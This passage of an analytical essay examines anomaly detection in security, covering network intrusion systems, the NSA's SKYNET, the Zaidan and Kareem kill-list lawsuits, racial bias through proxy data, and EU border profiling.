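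Amir and Kotef think this is bound to happen in any system that equates threat with deviation, but that claim goes further than the evidence. Some departures from a baseline have no social meaning, such as walking unusually fast to catch a train. Parts of the problem also have ordinary technical remedies. For example, a scanner that didn't sort passengers into two sexes would remove one cause of false alarms. Amir and Kotef limit their argument to screening that treats everybody as an equal risk, so it doesn't automatically extend to searches of phone records.

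Amir and Kotef are closer to Aradau and Blanke in one respect than they first appear. When the US government dismissed thousands of gay men and lesbians as security risks in the 1950s, it acted on an existing belief that homosexuals were deviant. At the scanner, nobody has to believe that transgender people are dangerous, because suspicion arises from a mismatch between a body and a model. Amir and Kotef treat this as new, which supports the claim that dissimilarity works differently from older ways of marking people out, but not the idea that the anomaly lies outside normality and abnormality.

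### Computer networks

Later scholars have found the clearest use for the concept in cybersecurity. Traditional intrusion detection software looks for signatures, which are known features of an attack, such as a sequence of bytes in a malicious file. Signatures can't catch an attack that nobody has seen before, and some malicious programs rewrite themselves to avoid a match. Security companies therefore also sell software that learns a network's usual traffic and reports departures from it.

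Aanonsen and Knudsen's *Riskification and the production of threat* (2025) uses this difference to compare two government programmes. EINSTEIN protects the networks of American federal agencies, and Prevent is the part of British counter-terrorism policy that tries to stop people from being drawn into terrorism.

Prevent starts from an idea of what a risky person is like. For years staff assessed people against 22 factors, including "a desire for excitement and adventure" and "being at a transitional time of life". The prison and probation service had developed the list from work with convicted terrorists, but Prevent applied it to people who had committed no crime. About 63% of the nearly 7,000 people referred in the year to 2023 were under 20, and the factor about a transitional time of life presumably applies to a large proportion of teenagers.

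EINSTEIN began monitoring traffic flow in 2003. Its second version added signatures and produced about 30,000 alerts on a typical day, and staff had to evaluate each one. The third, which the government announced in 2013, could automatically block some malicious traffic and came with pilot projects that looked for anomalies without signatures. Aanonsen and Knudsen argue that the anomaly in this third version is "a separate category of risk", neither friend nor enemy, neither normal nor abnormal. Prevent's assessors know what a threat means before they look for one, but the network's operators detect an irregularity and then work out what it means.

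That order of events is a real difference, and probably the best part of the comparison. EINSTEIN is weaker as evidence that anomalies are a separate category. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2018 that the system had only limited ability to identify threats through anomalies. In its description of the third version, which Aanonsen reproduces, operators still develop signatures from known signs of attack. The system also failed to detect the SolarWinds breach of federal networks, which came to light in 2020. Anomaly detection was largely an ambition in EINSTEIN, as it was at GCHQ. The comparison also isn't an independent test of Aradau and Blanke's idea, since it takes the definition of an anomaly from them. And the chapter describes anomaly detection as continuously updating the distinction between normal and abnormal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has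 left that distinction behind.

Aanonsen's next study, *Operationalising uncertainty* (2026), is more useful here because it draws on interviews with technical operators, engineers and institutional staff involved in Norway's national intrusion detection system. The state places sensors in the networks of companies and organisations that it considers critical infrastructure. In 2023 the armed forces took over a new version of the system that had cost 500 million kroner.

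The sensors mainly flag known threats. In NUPI's *Why AI and Automation Do Not Equal Better Security*, Aanonsen compares this to recognising a familiar face in a crowd. Such systems increasingly use machine learning to find anomalies as well, in the hope of seeing everything that happens on a network. According to the interviews, this creates new kinds of uncertainty. Most alerts are false alarms, and an alert about something unusual doesn't show why it might matter. Analysts have to interpret it from experience, and one spoke of trusting a "gut feeling". Aanonsen observes that almost anything can become suspicious once anything unusual can raise an alert.

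These findings support Aradau and Blanke up to the moment the alert appears. The operator may then know only that one machine is behaving unlike the others. To act on this, the operator has to decide whether the cause is an attacker, a fault or a new printer, and does so using established ideas about how attackers and printers behave. The anomaly may therefore be a separate category only briefly, from the calculation until someone first reads the result.

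Results about network traffic may not carry over to people. A machine usually has a purpose that its owner can state, so a printer that starts sending files abroad at three in the morning needs explaining, whereas a person may be awake at three for any number of reasons. Engineers can inspect the printer, find out whether the alert was right and adjust the detector within hours, but counter-terrorism staff may never learn whether someone they flagged would have done anything. Mistakes about people can also be more serious, since blocking harmless traffic for a minute is a nuisance, while treating a harmless person as a suspect can affect that person's liberty. Aanonsen and Knudsen recognise most of these differences, and leave open what would happen if counter-terrorism assessments came to rely on machine learning.

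Printers also don't belong to groups that people already distrust, so it is much easier to think of an anomaly as mere unevenness when the data concern machines. But anomalies in machine data can never be fully separated from people, because people use the machines. NUPI lists certain web searches and repeated wrong passwords among the things that can trigger an alert in a system like Norway's. An analyst who follows up either will usually trace it to a person, and will then have to judge whether that person's behaviour is normal.

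## Can people marked as anomalies contest it, and does race still matter?

An analyst can be wrong to judge someone's behaviour abnormal, and "Governing others" ends by explaining why that judgement is hard to contest. Official statistics sort people into named categories, such as the unemployed or the citizens of a particular country. People in such a category can find one another, argue that it is unfair and campaign against it. People flagged by a similarity calculation have no such category. They may share nothing except being unlike the rest of the data, and the result changes whenever the data do.

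Suppose that four people make 1, 1, 2 and 5 journeys abroad in a year. The person who makes five is flagged as an anomaly, at a distance of 3 from the nearest neighbour. The next year, two newcomers make 5 and 6 journeys while everybody else travels as before. The frequent traveller's distance falls to zero and the flag disappears. A campaign on behalf of people who travel five times a year would make little sense, because five journeys was unusual only compared with the other travellers in the first year.

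Aradau and Blanke also drew a political conclusion about race and gender. An anomaly detector doesn't need data on either, so it seems to bypass the older practices of marking people as dangerous by their skin colour or sex. They didn't think this had ended discrimination, but they left open how to connect a calculation without racial categories to the racism people still experience.

The argument about categories holds better for the calculation than for its results, because an outsider can sort the flagged people into groups that the software never used. If a detector flags 90 of 9,000 travellers from a majority group and 40 of 1,000 from a minority, the rates are 1% and 4%. If all these travellers are harmless, a member of the minority is four times as likely to face a false alarm, however often the distances between data points shift. But this comparison requires records of who was flagged,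 which security agencies rarely release. Secrecy may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the lack of a stable group, and a lawsuit that began in 2017 offers some evidence of this.

### The journalists and the Kill List

At the end of March 2017, Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist who appeared in the NSA's SKYNET slides, sued the Trump administration together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in rebel-held Syria. Both believed they were on the US government's "Kill List" and wanted a chance to challenge their inclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* explains that this is the colloquial name for a list of people whom the government considers lawful targets for killing or capture under a law Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the journalists' complaint, presidential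 guidance from 2013 covered selecting targets from metadata alone, even when officials didn't know who the person was.

The plaintiffs in *Zaidan v. Trump* first had to establish standing, the right to bring the case. In an American federal court, this requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on standing in June 2018. At that stage, a judge accepts the facts in a complaint as true but need not accept conclusions that the facts don't support.

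The government argued that Zaidan couldn't rely on a leaked document that was supposedly classified. Collyer disagreed, and accepted for the purposes of the ruling that SKYNET had listed him as a potential terrorist. She also accepted that he regularly met people with ties to terrorists and had interviewed their leaders. But to conclude that he was on the Kill List, she would have had to find it plausible that everyone on the SKYNET list was also on the Kill List. Zaidan had not alleged that the United States had attacked anyone else on the SKYNET list. Collyer called his conclusion "mere speculation presented as a fact" and dismissed his claims.

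Kareem had no leaked document, but he had survived five strikes in Syria between June and August 2016. Two hit the building where he worked, one hit a place he had just left, one destroyed a vehicle his staff had been using, and the last was an explosion a few yards from his car. According to the complaint, one strike used a Hellfire missile fired from a drone. The government replied that Syria was a battlefield and that other forces could have been responsible. Collyer agreed that this was possible, but a plaintiff at that stage needs only a plausible explanation, not the most likely one. She let three of Kareem's six claims proceed, including the claim that the government had denied him due process.

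The two sides then spent two months trying to settle. The government offered to review a written submission from Kareem and consider whether it had decided to target him or was thinking of doing so. He declined, and asked to see the information it already held so that he could rebut it. His reluctance is understandable, because a journalist can explain a particular meeting or journey but can hardly explain away every record that might have looked suspicious.

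Kareem wanted to know whether the United States had targeted him, how and why it had chosen him, and whether it had carried out the strikes. In January 2019 the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold information from a court when disclosure could endanger national security. Judge Collyer dismissed the case, *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that September. She accepted that even a yes or no answer could help a target evade attack and could expose the sources of the intelligence.

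Kareem had proposed a compromise from criminal trials, where special rules protect classified evidence while still letting the defence respond to it. Collyer replied that these rules apply when the government prosecutes someone. If it had charged Kareem with terrorism, it would have had to disclose any secret evidence material to his defence or drop the charges. Because he was instead suing to find out whether his government meant to kill him, the privilege was absolute.

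The appeal court never decided whether that was right. In *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson (2021) wrote for a three-judge panel that Kareem lacked standing after all. His case depended on at least one strike being both American and aimed at him. Several countries and armed groups were fighting in the area, his lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain the missile was a Hellfire, and other people were nearby each time. Henderson thought forces on the Syrian government's side were a more likely explanation, since Kareem worked for an outlet that gave access to the rebels' views. Zaidan had not appealed. In November 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear Kareem's case without giving a reason, according to *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* by Reprieve, a human rights organisation that had supported both men.

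### What the lawsuit reveals about algorithms

No court found that the United States had targeted either man, so no court examined how it might have chosen them. Zaidan could show that a program had given his phone a high score, but he had no evidence of an attack. Kareem described five attacks without evidence that they were American, or that a program had selected him.

Aradau and Blanke go further in their 2022 book, *Algorithmic Reason*, writing that both journalists had "most likely" been targeted through similar data collection and algorithms. This is a guess in Kareem's case. They also refer to drone strikes on five occasions, but the complaint attributed one strike to a drone and mentioned drones overhead before another.

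Aradau and Blanke argue that the 2018 ruling let Kareem's claim go ahead because explosions are part of ordinary experience, while the process that singled out Zaidan consisted of many small calculations that nobody could perceive. This is partly convincing, since Zaidan would never have known about SKYNET without a leak. But once he had the slides, Collyer was willing to consider them. He still lacked a link between a high score and an attack, which evidence that the United States had killed others on the same list might have supplied. The appeal court then rejected Kareem's claim as well, although he had experienced the explosions himself.

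An older case suggests that algorithms were not the main obstacle. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen in Yemen, sued to stop the United States from killing his son. The government regarded the son as a leader of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, a conventional, named enemy. A judge dismissed the suit, partly because the father lacked standing, and an American drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi the following year.

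By contrast, organisations that the State Department designates as terrorist can challenge the decision in court. In 1999 the appeal court agreed to review one designation because Congress had written standards for such decisions into law. Kareem asked for similar protections for people on the Kill List, but Collyer answered that this was a matter for Congress. The ability to contest a listing therefore depends a great deal on whether the law requires notice, reasons and a standard that a judge can apply.

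An algorithm can still make it harder to give reasons. An official could summarise an informant's accusation in a sentence, but SKYNET's score depended on many measurements at once, and Zaidan might not be able to tell from a summary which fact to dispute. If an agency had to give reasons, it might use simpler methods or look for other evidence before acting on a score.

### The enemy multiple

*Algorithmic Reason* also revises the argument about enemies. Aradau and Blanke wrote of a "mutation" in the article, but in the book they describe the rise of algorithms more cautiously as a "distinctive, but not radically rupturing transformation". They still distinguish the anomaly from the enemy and from the abnormal criminal, but pay more attention to how these figures combine.

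They call the combination the "enemy multiple", after *The Body Multiple* by the Dutch philosopher Annemarie Mol. Mol studied how different parts of a hospital dealt with the same disease. Surgeons and pathologists examined different things with different tools, and the staff had to coordinate the results to treat each patient. Similarly, an enemy may be a barbarian in a politician's speech, an "unlawful combatant" in a legal memo and a cluster of points on an analyst's screen.

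Peter Galison, a historian of science whom Aradau and Blanke discuss, provides a historical precedent for the idea. He identified three pictures of the enemy in the Second World War. Propaganda portrayed the Germans and especially the Japanese in racist terms. For bomber crews, the enemy was an anonymous population far below. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worked on predicting the paths of aircraft, imagined an opponent that behaved like a machine. Race seems to matter less in each successive picture, but all three existed during the same war.

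This is an improvement on the claim that the other appears as an anomaly "rather than" an enemy. It accounts for how an analyst can treat Zaidan's phone as a data point while a colleague treats Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda. According to the book, once Zaidan had become an anomaly, he could be "folded onto" the figure of a dangerous courier. But SKYNET's software learned from known couriers, so the enemy was part of the calculation from the beginning.

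Aradau and Blanke see no sign that anyone found it contradictory to label Zaidan both an al-Qaeda member and an Al Jazeera employee. They conclude that anomaly detection dispenses with contradictions, so a person can be both a journalist and a terrorist suspect, and his profession is no defence. But the software produced only a score, so the labels must have come from people or from another database. An analyst who noticed the Al Jazeera label could have asked whether reporting explained his travel, and the slides don't show whether anyone did.

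### Does nanoracism answer the question about race?

Aradau and Blanke argue that racism returns in anomaly detection through details that don't mention race. They draw on the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, who distinguishes the "hydraulic" racism of state institutions from "nanoracism", a prejudice based on skin colour that people express in small, seemingly harmless everyday gestures. In their account, anomaly detection works at a similarly small scale. The length of a phone call or a night away from home means little on its own, but software can combine many such details into a profile of a dangerous person, whom the military can then expose to the risk of death.

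The comparison with Mbembe's nanoracism is suggestive, but it mostly labels the open question without answering it. Nanoracism begins with prejudice, which seems to be missing from the calculation. Both involve small details, but that doesn't explain how the details come to disadvantage one group more than another. A bank could use a small detail such as a conference call to detect fraud without any racial effect.

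In SKYNET, the clearest connection to race or nationality is the NSA's decision to search phones in Pakistan. Whatever features the software used, nearly everyone it wrongly flagged would be living there, and people in countries the NSA did not search in this way were not exposed to the same errors. Seeing this does not require a theory of tiny differences, and an unbiased detector would not change it.

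Aradau and Blanke also use a definition from the American geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore, for whom racism is the production and exploitation of "group-differentiated vulnerabilities to premature death" by the state or outside the law. This definition is more useful because researchers can investigate it. They could ask who lives in the areas that an agency searches, how often it flags harmless people from different groups, and what happens to those people afterwards. But if people marked as anomalies have no group that could support a public claim, as Aradau and Blanke maintain, it is hard to see how anyone could show that they are vulnerable as a group. Aradau and Blanke could resolve this by accepting that researchers can identify a group from the software's effects even if the software doesn't represent that group.

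### Race without a racial category

Sharma and Nijjar (2023), in *Post-racial politics, pre-emption and in/security*, are much more certain that race remains central. They argue that counter-terrorism software renews racial oppression while appearing neutral. They call this "post-racial", meaning that institutions claim to have moved beyond race while racism continues in other forms. Their discussion of prediction draws on Aradau and Blanke's other 2017 paper, about big data, so their argument doesn't directly test the one about anomalies.

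They explain more specifically how race can enter a calculation that doesn't mention it. HunchLab, a program for forecasting crime in American cities, used data such as the weather and the locations of bars and bus stops, because its makers hoped to avoid some of the bias in police records. But where neighbourhoods are segregated, the amenities on a street can indicate the race of its residents. Sharma and Nijjar list travel destinations, country of origin and signs of religious practice among the data that counter-terrorism software might use. A detector could identify many Muslims from these without a column for religion.

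Feedback can make the problem worse. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded eleven offences in the first and ten in the second. If software sends every extra patrol to the district with more recorded crime, officers will find more offences in the first, and the gap in recorded crime will grow. An unsupervised detector doesn't have this problem at first, because it doesn't learn from earlier decisions, but it will if it starts learning from analysts' verdicts, as DARPA planned for ADAMS.

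Sharma and Nijjar also question whether anyone can predict terrorism. They cite a 2019 study by Weisi Guo of more than 30,000 attacks in over 7,000 cities, which found that the timing of attacks was random and largely independent of earlier ones. Sharma and Nijjar think this suggests that prediction mainly serves to produce suspects. That doesn't follow, because the study concerns when attacks happen, whereas programs like SKYNET and ADAMS try to identify the people involved. People planning an attack can leave unusual traces even if its timing is unpredictable.

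Aradau and Blanke's broadest claim is that race drives the whole logic of acting against threats before they appear, even where the software uses no racial category and nobody can observe race in the result. It is hard to imagine what evidence would count against this. Another weakness is that in their main counter-terrorism example, Britain's Prevent programme, people rather than anomaly detectors assess those referred. The explanation that bias enters through proxies, data that stand in for race, is better because someone with access to the records could check it. If removing travel destinations from a detector made false-alarm rates equal across racial groups, the destinations were probably carrying the bias. If the gap remained, researchers would have to look for another source.

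### Borders, equality law and the wish to be unreadable

The same problem arises on a larger scale at borders. Under a 2018 regulation, the European Union's travel authorisation system, ETIAS, is to screen visitors who don't need visas. The regulation provides for an "algorithm enabling profiling", which compares applications with indicators of risks such as illegal immigration. Frontex, the EU's border agency, sets the indicators, using patterns in data on matters such as overstays and refusals of entry. The European Commission has also considered software that would group applications by similarities the software itself identified. Legal scholars call such a group a "cluster". Its members may never have met, and they may be placed in a different cluster the following month.

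The geographer Louise Amoore, whom Sharma and Nijjar quote, calls the feature space in such systems "always also a political space", because someone or something has to decide which features matter. Equality law usually protects people on grounds such as race, religion or sex, so it is hard to apply to clusters. A traveller would struggle to prove that an official treated them worse because of their race if the software had compared only travel dates, occupations and routes.

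But European equality law also covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Such a claim would need evidence like the comparison of false alarm rates for majority and minority travellers. The disadvantage can persist even if the clusters change every week. Collecting the evidence may be difficult, especially if the agency doesn't record ethnicity.

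One common remedy for bias, associated with the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini's work on face recognition, is to include more varied people in the training data. Some critics don't want better representation in these systems, which can give the state even more information about people it already watches closely. An alternative draws on the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant, who argued for a right to opacity, meaning that people shouldn't have to make themselves fully understandable to others to be accepted. At borders, this suggests defending people's ability to remain unreadable instead of helping the software read them correctly.

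The objection to more data collection is serious, but opacity is a risky protection against anomaly detection in particular. The Frankfurt police found Rolf Heissler because his alias had no other records, and an innocent person with few records could stand out in the same way. Opacity is safer when most people share it, as with encrypted messages today.
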